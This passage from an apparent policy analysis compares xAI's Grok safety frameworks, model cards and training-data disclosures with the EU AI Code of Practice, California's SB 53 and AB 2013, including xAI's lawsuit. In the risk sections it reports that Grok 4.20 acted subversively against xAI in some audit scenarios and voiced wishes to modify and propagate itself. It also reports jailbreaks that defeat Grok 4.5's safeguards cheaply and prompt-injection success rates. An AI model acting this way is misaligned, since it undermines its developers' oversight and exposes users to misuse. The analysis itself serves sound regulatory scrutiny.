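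Signatories of the Code also commit to providing enough resources for incident reporting. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is too few to cover every hour of the week, although the monitoring team xAI promised in May may have been separate.

Posts have one clear advantage over confidential reports because anyone can check them. Virginia could quote Grok's instructions in its lawsuit because xAI had published them, as it had promised to do after the May incident. Formal reporting doesn't guarantee candour either. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk.

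xAI published no detailed post about the image incident, and no report of it is public. Its reported statements described fixes and blamed users but did not explain how the tool had passed its checks before launch. If its January statements were false, as Virginia claims, they probably did not violate SB 53, which requires accuracy only in statements about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework. Virginia sued under its consumer protection law instead.

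### What xAI may have reported in confidence

xAI may have reported the image case to the AI Office. It may also have told California about an incident that never became public, such as a model deceiving the company during internal use.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly public summary of critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will anonymise the summary, so it won't identify xAI even if the company has filed a report. But a total of zero would suggest that neither xAI nor any other developer had reported an incident in the law's first year, because the Office must review every report a developer submits. Commitment 9 does not provide for a similar public summary of reports to the AI Office.

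## How does xAI's practice compare with the EU Code's safety and security chapter?

xAI's June 2026 framework follows the structure of the Code's safety and security chapter, often in nearly the same words, but leaves out most of the specifics the chapter asks for. It has no measurable risk tiers, no forecasts and no division of responsibility beyond unnamed "risk owners". xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version, which would fill several of these gaps. Grok 4.5's weakness against jailbreaks is a harder problem, because the chapter requires safeguards that withstand attack.

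The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

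| Item | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of its internal approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full report, with only national-security redactions, by the time the model goes on the EU market | A summary, on the same condition |
| Detailed records of architecture, tests and safeguards | Anything it requests; developers keep these for at least ten years | Nothing |
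| Criteria for choosing outside evaluators after release | The published criteria | The criteria |

Measure 10.2 is vague about when developers must publish summaries, but publication is probably the normal expectation for a new frontier model. The Code separately excuses developers from publishing summaries for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, and this exception would be pointless if they could usually avoid publishing anyway. A developer could still argue that a summary is unnecessary because the AI Office can assess the risks without the public's help. Developers that do publish may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards.

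xAI does not appear to have published a separate EU framework or anything labelled as a summary of a Model Report. The June framework seems to serve both jurisdictions. xAI cites the Code in its footnotes and mentions an "evaluation report" that it may need to update, which could be the Model Report. Its model cards are the closest thing to public summaries.

Anthropic, which signed the whole Code, describes its capability tiers in its separate compliance framework. xAI could also have used METR's (2025) public-domain template for a framework under the Code. The template's headings include estimated timelines to higher tiers, independent external assessors and the definition of responsibilities, which are among the topics where xAI's framework is weakest.

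### The framework and its forecasts

Under Commitment 1, a developer must create a "state-of-the-art" framework, follow it and keep it up to date. In the framework, the developer must explain when it will run extra tests, how it decides that a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each risk tier would require, and whether governments or other outside parties influence the decision to proceed.

xAI covers the first of these best. It lists four events that may prompt further testing, such as a serious incident or the release of an updated model. It doesn't justify the choice of events, as the Code requires, and it doesn't match any safeguards to tiers. Nor does it describe a role for outside parties in its decisions.

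The Code also requires the developer to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the developer explains its assumptions. This gives the developer and the AI Office time to prepare stronger safeguards.

xAI publishes no forecasts. In December, xAI listed a survey of employees' projections of capability gains among the things it might publish, but it dropped this from the June version. A forecast would have been useful on cyberattacks, where xAI's December assessment was out of date within six months.

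Each update to the framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining "how and why" the text changed. The June framework has only the date. xAI could have given the AI Office a changelog separately. A published changelog could also have served as the justification that SB 53 requires for material changes.

The chapter also requires a developer to approve its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. xAI's June framework took effect eight days before Grok 4.5 launched. If xAI approved the framework only on the day it took effect, that would have been too late for an EU launch, but xAI left the EU out of that launch.

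### The four named risks

Under Commitment 2, developers must identify the systemic risks from each model and write scenarios showing how those risks could lead to harm. Developers can decide whether a risk counts as systemic, except for four risks that they must always assess. The table shows what xAI's model cards report on each of these four.

| Risk | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
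| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Knowledge and laboratory tests in biology, knowledge test in chemistry | Similar tests, plus refusals on all four | Similar, plus harder dual-use biology questions |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception and sycophancy, sabotage audit, outside audit | Tests of honesty and sycophancy | Tests of honesty and sycophancy |
| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and a knowledge test | Exploit-building and refusal tests | Similar, plus web attacks, code repair and outside evaluation |
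| Harmful manipulation | One word game | None | None |

Among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks, xAI tests biological risks most thoroughly. Its chemistry capability tests are less thorough and use multiple-choice questions, while its radiological and nuclear tests measure only whether the model refuses. Refusal tests do not measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusals.

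xAI's conclusion is also narrower than the risk. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI finds limited uplift for "an already-trained actor". The Code's definition includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which also covers people without training. They may have more to gain from a patient tutor than an expert does, so a finding about experts does not settle the question.

The Code defines **loss of control** as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, which is relevant to this risk, the model acted subversively against xAI in 4% of the scenarios designed to provoke such behavior, down from 12% for Grok 4. When xAI separately asked what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its intelligence and propagate itself. Such answers are weak evidence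 of what a model would do, but they are a reason to keep testing. The next two cards report no comparable audit.

The Code also lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible source of this risk. xAI measures a similar ability with an internal test of 29 tasks from its engineers' work, such as debugging training runs. Grok 4.3 scored 40.6%, Grok 4.5 57.1% and Grok 4.6 61.1%. xAI reports these scores as a measure of capability and draws no conclusion from them about control.

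xAI reports substantial testing on cyber offence, including outside evaluators' work on Grok 4.6, but it doesn't provide a decision rule. It doesn't say which risk tier its current models fall into, or how much further a model could improve before xAI would withhold it.

**Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, for instance through personalised persuasion over a long conversation. xAI added this risk to the framework in June, but it is the only one of the four without its own section.

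The Grok 4.20 card reports one test, a game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword. The first model can't use the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, partly because the game is "particularly simple".

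This reasoning has some logic, since a model that fails at easy manipulation is less likely to succeed at hard manipulation. But the opponent was a version of Grok 3 Mini, not a person, and tricking a model into saying a word is different from changing someone's political beliefs. A low score could also mean that xAI didn't get the best performance out of the model. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and a test that xAI itself calls particularly simple is unlikely to qualify on its own.

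SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 has no manipulation test. The closest substitute measures whether the model frames its answers to favour one side of a contentious issue, and the model's bias rate was 20.4%. Bias isn't necessarily strategic, but it matters more in a model that answers questions on a large social network. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't include the bias test.

### Sexual images as a possible systemic risk

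When listing possible risks, a developer must also draw on a longer set of examples in the Code's appendix. These include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so xAI had agreed to consider these harms five months before Grok users began producing such images in large numbers.

xAI could have considered them and concluded that they were not systemic, since they don't require an advanced model. But it would have to describe that process in its Model Report. The Code also treats new tools and changes in a model's use as possible reasons to update the report, and the update must come before a deliberate change reaches the market. If the image tools worked through a Grok language model covered by these duties, xAI should at least have checked whether its earlier risk assessment still held.

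This omission is harder to excuse in the Grok 4.20 card, which xAI published three months after the scandal. The card states that the model can generate images on grok.com and X through a tool called Grok Imagine, but it reports no test of what happens when users ask for sexual images of real people. The later cards report that the models complied with none of the requests in a child-safety test, but those models produce only text, so the result is little evidence of how the image tool behaves.

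### Risk analysis and independent evaluation

Commitment 3 divides risk analysis into gathering background information, testing the model, modelling how harm could occur, estimating its probability and severity, and monitoring the model after release. The June framework lists all five, but mostly repeats the methods the Code allows, including "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait). A reader can't tell which of these methods xAI uses.

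The risk estimates can be as simple as a label such as "moderate", but xAI's cards don't provide even that for most risks. xAI concluded overall that Grok 4.20 did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations", which is informative only if the earlier models were acceptably safe.

The tests must also bring out a model's full abilities. xAI does one important thing right by running most of its capability tests without safeguards. But it appears to have tested Grok 4.6 below its maximum "thinking effort", the setting for how much the model reasons before answering. In the card, xAI reports some engineering results at both "high" and the stronger "xhigh", and the stronger setting raised the score on an electrical engineering test from 53% to 60%. All the cyber results with a stated setting, and the biology results xAI compares with Grok 4.5's, are at "high". The difference may be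 small on multiple-choice tests, but an attacker would presumably use the strongest setting.

The Code goes well beyond SB 53 on outside evaluation. California asks developers to describe their use of third parties, while the Code requires qualified, independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its scores on relevant tests must be no higher, apart from negligible or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other reason to expect greater risk.
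- The developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Grok 4.6 would probably not qualify for the first exception on cyber offence, because it clearly outscored Grok 4.5 on hazardous hacking knowledge and on exploiting web applications. Whether it would qualify on biology and chemistry is less clear, because some scores rose and others fell. Grok 4.5 could serve as the reference model only if it had passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office had received its Model Report.

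The Grok 4.6 card reports outside evaluation of hacking ability and of radiological and nuclear refusals, but none of biology, loss of control or manipulation. xAI discusses LatchBio's biology tests of the model in a separate publication, *Biosecurity at the frontier*. Outsiders audited an early version of Grok 4.20 for deception and scheming, so xAI is evidently able to arrange such audits. The Grok 4.5 card names no outside tester for any of the four risks, although the Grok 4.6 card attributes the radiological and nuclear results for both models to Scale AI.

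After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators and promise not to retaliate against those who follow basic rules. Neither the June framework nor the cards contain such criteria, though xAI may have published them elsewhere.

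### Risk tiers and safety margins

Commitment 4 requires a developer to define the level of risk it will accept. For each of the four named risks, the developer must set measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can choose different criteria if tiers don't suit them.

xAI promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which is what the Code requires. But the public framework doesn't define a single tier, so nobody outside can check whether a model has reached one. The December limits would not have been enough either, since neither measured capabilities.

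The developer must also apply a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail. Suppose xAI set a tier at 75% on the Virology Capabilities Test. With a five-point margin, it would have to act at 70%, which neither Grok 4.5 (65.5%) nor Grok 4.6 (67.4%) reaches. With a ten-point margin, it would have to act at 65%, which both models exceed. The tier and margins in this example are invented, but they show why xAI's promise of "appropriate safety margins" means little until xAI states their size.

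### Safeguards that have to withstand attack

Commitment 5 is short and demanding. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. SB 53 has no equivalent.

FAR.AI's finding that an attacker could defeat Grok 4.5's safeguards in every tested domain for about $58 therefore matters more under the Code than under SB 53. The finding does not prove a breach, because what counts as "sufficiently" robust depends on how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. But two rivals did far better in the same tests, which suggests that much stronger protection was feasible. A developer that relies on refusals to make a capable model acceptable would struggle to justify safeguards that can be defeated for so little money.

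In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI also discloses some weaknesses. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, attacks succeeded 33% of the time. When auditors replaced the model's system prompt, it cooperated with misuse in 32% of scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the second result to the model's improved ability to follow instructions. That may be right, but business customers can often write their own system prompts, so the weakness could matter in ordinary use.

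Newer models may be better. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported improvements in Grok 4.7, which xAI launched on 21 September.

### The security goal

Under Commitment 6, a developer must state which attackers its security is designed to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code defines such an outside group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

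In December, xAI claimed that its security could prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. That phrase could describe a single hobbyist or a large criminal gang, so readers cannot tell whether xAI meant to meet the Code's standard. The claim also left out insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy their own weights.

The June framework is better because it adds insiders and state-sponsored attackers to the goal. If xAI literally means to defend against states, that goal is far more demanding than stopping the €1 million operation described in the Code. But xAI doesn't publish the level of skill or resources it expects these attackers to have.

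The Code also lists specific protections, although a developer can substitute others that achieve the same purpose. xAI mentions several of the listed ones, such as encrypted weights and restricted access. It doesn't mention a register of every copy of the weights, background checks on staff with access to them, or isolation that would stop a model from copying itself. These omissions are easier to justify than the missing risk tiers, because a public list of defences could help an attacker.

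### What a Model Report contains

The Model Report, under Commitment 7, is the main document through which the AI Office can check a developer's work on a particular model. It must include:

- a description of the model, how the developer trained it and how it should behave, including its system prompt
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which that justification would fail
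- all relevant test results, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test
- outside evaluators' reports where available, or an explanation of why the developer used no outside evaluators
- the safeguards and security measures, including the safeguards' limitations
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI systems

xAI's cards contain many of the test results but very little of the reasoning. None of the three lists conditions that would make xAI reconsider a release, or provides random samples of the models' answers. The samples would be particularly useful for xAI's internal tests, because outsiders can't see the questions or judge the grading. A public summary could leave them out, but it must describe the results of the risk assessment, and a list of scores doesn't do this for loss of control or manipulation.

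The Code's deadline for a Model Report is more flexible than California's deadline for a transparency report. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must still submit an interim report without delay, including its justification for proceeding. A delay of five or six days, like that of the Grok 4.5 card, could therefore be lawful for a full Model Report in the EU, even though it was too long for a transparency report under SB 53.

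The developer must then update the report if something undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months unless, for example, a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### Four responsibilities and the records behind them

Commitment 8 requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives in charge of research or products, monitoring to a different executive, and assurance to an internal auditor.

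xAI's frameworks clearly assign only ownership. The December version also had risk owners audit compliance, a job that the Code's model arrangement gives to someone else. The June version's compliance reviews might provide some assurance, but xAI doesn't say who conducts them or whether they report to the board.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) confirms that developers must describe this allocation in their frameworks and provides a detailed checklist. The four responsibilities were already in the Code when xAI signed it, though xAI could reasonably say that this guidance came four months after its June framework. The Code also requires adequate staff for these roles, a requirement that would have been difficult to meet with a safety team as small as Grok's reportedly was in 2025.

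Commitment 10 also requires signatories to keep records, including of key decisions in managing risk and the reasons for choosing particular methods. Nobody outside xAI and the AI Office can tell whether xAI has these records.

### Where the Code asks for more than SB 53

| Subject | SB 53 | The Code | xAI's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risks above a minimum level of harm | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies as systemic | Names all four, gives details on three |
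| Thresholds | A description of any thresholds and how the developer uses them | Measurable tiers for the four risks, with safety margins | Mentions tiers and margins, defines none |
| Forecasts | None | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Outside evaluation | A description of the developer's approach | Required, with two exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Security | A description of how the developer protects weights | A stated goal and measures that meet it | Promises a goal and names types of attacker |
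| Governance | A description of internal practices | Four assigned responsibilities | Risk owners and compliance reviews |
| Publication | The whole framework, minus justified redactions | A summary, when necessary | The framework, with no stated redactions |

The Code requires more of a developer in every row except the last. California relies on the public to judge a framework, so it requires publication and sets few standards. The EU gives a regulator much more information, so it can require less to be published. A developer subject to both laws can't use the Code's confidentiality to avoid California's publication duty. If xAI has defined risk tiers for the AI Office and uses them as its thresholds for catastrophic risk, it should also describe them in the framework it publishes under SB 53, or explain why it has redacted them.

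### Why gaps in public documents do not prove a breach

xAI has a reasonable defence to much of this comparison. The Code sends the full framework and Model Reports to the AI Office, so the forecasts, tiers and division of responsibility could all exist there. The duty to publish summaries is conditional. Some models may also fall outside the duties for now: xAI did not launch Grok 4.5 in the EU, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

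Outside comparisons measure disclosure better than compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' public frameworks, including xAI's of August 2025, with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibilities. That is a fair way to compare what companies tell the public, but a company with a detailed confidential framework could do badly in this comparison.

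The defence has limits. When xAI claims in the Grok 4.6 card that the model is below its thresholds, it cites the public June framework, not a confidential one. If a fuller version with thresholds existed, it would have been natural to mention it there. The defence also doesn't explain FAR.AI's results, which came from attacking the model itself. Not releasing a model in the EU delays its Model Report, but the framework must still take into account models xAI is developing.

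Access to the confidential documents might not settle everything either. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is only partly true of xAI, because the Code requires signatories to justify accepting risks and explain how they decided to proceed. But xAI writes the tiers it uses to judge its own models, so a Model Report could be complete and still rest on a weak standard. The AI Office would then have to show that the tiers were not "appropriate", which is much harder than showing that they were missing.

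## What does xAI disclose about its training data, and what is it contesting in court?

xAI has published an EU training-data summary covering Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, and a short statement for California whose list of models ends at Grok 4.1. Both describe the data in broad categories. The EU summary leaves out the list of crawled websites that the Commission's template requires, and several earlier Grok models seem to have no EU summary at all. xAI is also suing to block the Californian law, AB 2013. Its trade-secret claim looks weak, and the EU summary has probably made it weaker. Its free-speech claim is more serious and could threaten parts of SB 53 as well.

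### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four duties.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What xAI has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model, its training and its tests | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Parts of it, in model cards |
| Information for companies that build products on the model | Those companies | Parts of it, in model cards |
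| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody by default, since the Act requires a policy but not its publication | A short description in the training summary |
| A summary of training content, on the Commission's template | The public | One summary, for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 |

xAI owes all four. The two chapters of the Code that it refused to sign only offer a way to prove compliance with the first three. The Code doesn't cover the summary, for which the Commission issued a separate template that signatories and non-signatories alike must use.

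EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. A provider must set out in its copyright policy how it finds and respects those reservations.

### What xAI's EU summary contains

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) helps identify which company a regulator would address. It names SpacexAI LLC as the provider, gives the company's former name as xAI LLC in a footnote, and lists an authorised representative in Tallinn, Estonia.

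The current version, dated 12 August 2026, treats Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. It lists the same day as the date xAI placed Grok 4.6 on the EU market, so this version was on time. Grok 4.5 wasn't available in the EU at launch, which gave xAI a defense that it doesn't have for Grok 4.6.

| Template field | xAI's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | Nothing; these are the top bands |
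| Large public datasets | "Publicly available sources from the Internet" | The datasets' names |
| Licensed data | Yes, text and images | Nothing |
| Other private datasets | Yes, described in general terms | Little, if none of the datasets is publicly known |
| Crawled websites | Mostly categories, such as educational and government sites | The list of domains; xAI names only X |
| User data | Interactions with Grok | The other services it collected data from |
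| AI-generated data | Grok 4.3 and unnamed models | Grok 4.5 |
| Copyright opt-outs | xAI respects instructions not to train on crawled content | The protocols it follows |

The missing list of domains is the clearest shortfall. Under the template, large providers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. xAI writes only that the biggest domains "may comprise a mix" of several kinds of site. It also says that it ran its crawler from January 2024 to June 2026, but a newspaper or photo library can't tell from these statements whether xAI used its website.

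The summary describes X as a public source throughout. xAI trained on posts, images and video from X, and it says it excludes data from users who have opted out of training. It doesn't disclose how much of its training data came from X.

The summary's section on user data is incomplete. xAI ticks the box for data from its other services but describes only conversations with Grok, although it writes elsewhere in the summary that Grok 4.6 trained on anonymised workflow data from the coding tool Cursor. The Grok 4.6 model card also says Grok 4.5 generated some of the training examples, but the summary names only Grok 4.3.

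On copyright, xAI writes that it uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude, which is weaker than promising to exclude the listed sites. The summary doesn't mention robots.txt, the standard file listing what crawlers may not collect from a website, although the field is meant for the opt-out protocols that the provider honours. Signatories to the Code's copyright chapter commit to following robots.txt. xAI may well follow it too, but it doesn't commit to doing so in the summary.

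### How other providers' summaries compare

xAI's summary is fairly typical for a large developer. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compares 11 summaries from nine providers. Six report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including those for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5. So does the summary for SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. The top band has no upper limit, so xAI's answer reveals very little about the size of its dataset.

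The questions about sources are more useful. xAI, OpenAI and Meta each report using all six kinds of data: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic. Swiss AI reports only public datasets for its Apertus model, and Bria reports only licensed images. Google answered only three of the six questions, so xAI gave a more complete answer than Google on this part of the form.

Bria gave more precise answers, with figures of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images, where the template required only a range. But Bria's business is unusual. Its selling point is that it licensed everything, so it has little reason to be vague. Maynard notes that nobody has audited any of these figures.

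### Which Grok models have no EU summary

Maynard, writing in July 2026, calls the Grok 4.5 summary xAI's first. The Article 53 duties had then applied to new models for almost a year, during which xAI had released at least five:

- Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025
- Grok 4 Fast, in September 2025
- Grok 4.1, in November 2025
- Grok 4.20, probably by March 2026
- Grok 4.3, in April 2026

xAI owed a summary for each of these that it placed on the EU market as a new model. It has two possible defences. One is that a given model was not available in the EU, which is hard to check for each release. The other is the transition period to August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This clearly covers Grok 3 and Grok 4, so xAI doesn't owe summaries for those yet.

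The extension applies to individual models rather than to the company as a whole. But the Commission's guidance treats a provider's later work on the same pretraining run as part of the same model, so a later model built from Grok 4 could have the same deadline as Grok 4.

xAI's own dates give some idea of which models might qualify. In its Californian statement, xAI writes that Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast all began training around September 2024. That would fit a shared pretraining run, although it is weak evidence of one. Grok 4.1 began training around May 2025, which suggests a separate run, and Grok 4.3 reportedly had a new architecture. The transition period is therefore a plausible excuse for the two "Fast" models, a doubtful one for Grok 4.1 and a poor one for Grok 4.3. There is too little public information about Grok 4.20's origins to judge.

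Grok 4.7 came out in September 2026, after the date on the current summary. It is unclear whether xAI has updated the summary to cover it.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on the same day as SB 53 but covers far more systems. It applies to any generative AI system made publicly available to Californians since January 2022, with narrow exceptions for security, aviation and defence. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so xAI can't argue that Grok 4.5 is too small to be covered.

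A developer must post its disclosure before it releases a system or a substantial update, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An update is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, including through fine-tuning. Almost every numbered Grok release would meet that test.

The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the list of topics from the court's order. xAI responded with a statement of about a page at the end of its December 2025 framework.

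| AB 2013 topic | xAI's statement |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Vague. Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors and internal data, with no names |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | Vague. Refers to xAI's general mission of truth-seeking and scientific discovery |
| 3. Number of data points | Answered. Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Missing. Repeats the list of sources and adds training techniques |
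| 5. Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or are all in the public domain | Vague. Some public-domain data, and other data that xAI has "the necessary rights" to use |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Answered. It bought or licensed some |
| 7. Personal information | Vague. The data "may incidentally include" it |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Vague. Same wording |
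| 9. Cleaning and processing, and their purpose | Vague. xAI cleans or modifies data to help with training |
| 10. Period of collection | Answered. Since March 2023, and continuing |
| 11. Dates of first use | Answered up to Grok 4.1, with a start date for each model |
| 12. Synthetic data | Answered. Yes, including for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning |

xAI uses the word "incidentally" to describe personal information in its training data, which is strange because it also lists its users as a source of that data. People tell chatbots about their health, jobs and families, so a company that trains on those conversations should expect to find personal information in them.

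Like xAI's statement, other developers' disclosures are vague. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's also groups its data into broad sources and covers all its systems together. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so. If California accepts those disclosures, it would struggle to reject xAI's statement merely for being broad.

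xAI's December statement omits the types of data, which xAI could have covered in one sentence about text, images, audio and video. The statement also predates every model that xAI has released in 2026. xAI might have posted a newer version, but Popular AI was still citing the December document as xAI's disclosure on 30 November 2026. The public EU summary fills some of the gap by describing the types of data for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. It does not cover Grok 4.20 or Grok 4.3, or give the date when xAI first used each dataset.

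### The trade-secret claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its statement the next day. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company calls the statement a precaution and sees "a material risk" that California will find it insufficient. It asked the court to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

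xAI did win one point. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the state had argued that xAI faced no real threat and so had no right to sue. The judge disagreed, because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out enforcement.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. A trade secret has to be valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner has to make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI claims such secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It makes two versions of the claim:

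- Publication destroys a secret completely, so AB 2013 takes the property outright, much as if the state had seized land.
- Even if the law does not go that far, it interferes so much with the property's value, and with what xAI could expect when it invested, that the state owes compensation.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which the first version has succeeded for trade secrets. He also points out that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. A clever filtering method could be a valuable secret, but AB 2013 doesn't require xAI to publish it.

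The second version is more conventional, and its strongest point is that AB 2013 applies retroactively to 2022. xAI started developing models in early 2023, before the bill existed, and can't undo the release of Grok 1. The argument is much weaker for newer models. The governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month xAI says it began training Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI could reply that it had already invested in the datasets by then, but it can hardly argue that it built Grok 4.5 without knowing about the law.

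Judge Bernal rejected both versions because xAI had not identified its secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". For example, xAI had explained why an AI company might want to hide its use of a particular legal database. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

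xAI might object that it can't describe a secret in a public lawsuit without losing it. But courts can seal such evidence, and xAI's own motion cites a protective order for training data in a case against OpenAI. It could repair this weakness if the case continues.

### The compelled-speech claim

xAI's second argument is that AB 2013 forces it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests the courts apply:

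- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the state can require factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

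xAI wants strict scrutiny. Its best precedent is a victory by its sister company. Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, writing for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X against a law that required social media companies to report on their content-moderation policies. xAI argues that AB 2013 similarly forces it to communicate a message it would rather not.

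The comparison is only partly convincing. A company's policy on hate speech reflects opinions about a divisive subject, whereas the date on which it collected a dataset is a fact. xAI tries to address this difference by arguing that California wants to expose biased data and so influence what Grok says. Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. xAI had quoted a phrase about biased data that came from a labour federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator.

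California argues that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare AI systems and understand their limits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and groups in support of the state, compares the summaries to an ingredient label. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, also supports a relaxed test for laws of this kind.

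The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought some consumers could use the information, since someone might reasonably want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data. But he left open whether AB 2013 requires more disclosure than necessary, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning. That wasn't enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of success, but it was the closest xAI came on any of its claims.

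### The vagueness claim and the appeal

xAI's third argument is that nobody can tell what AB 2013 requires. The law does not define "dataset", and xAI complains that it can't know whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". Judge Bernal answered that the statute lists what the summary must contain, and that xAI uses the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. This seems right for most of the twelve topics. xAI has a better point about the words "but not limited to", which leave the list open-ended.

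The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused the case in his court until the Ninth Circuit does, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the Ninth Circuit could rule against xAI solely because the evidence is still limited. This is probably the most likely result. xAI would then return to Judge Bernal and could try to prove its case with more evidence.

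### Whether the EU summary weakens the trade-secret claim

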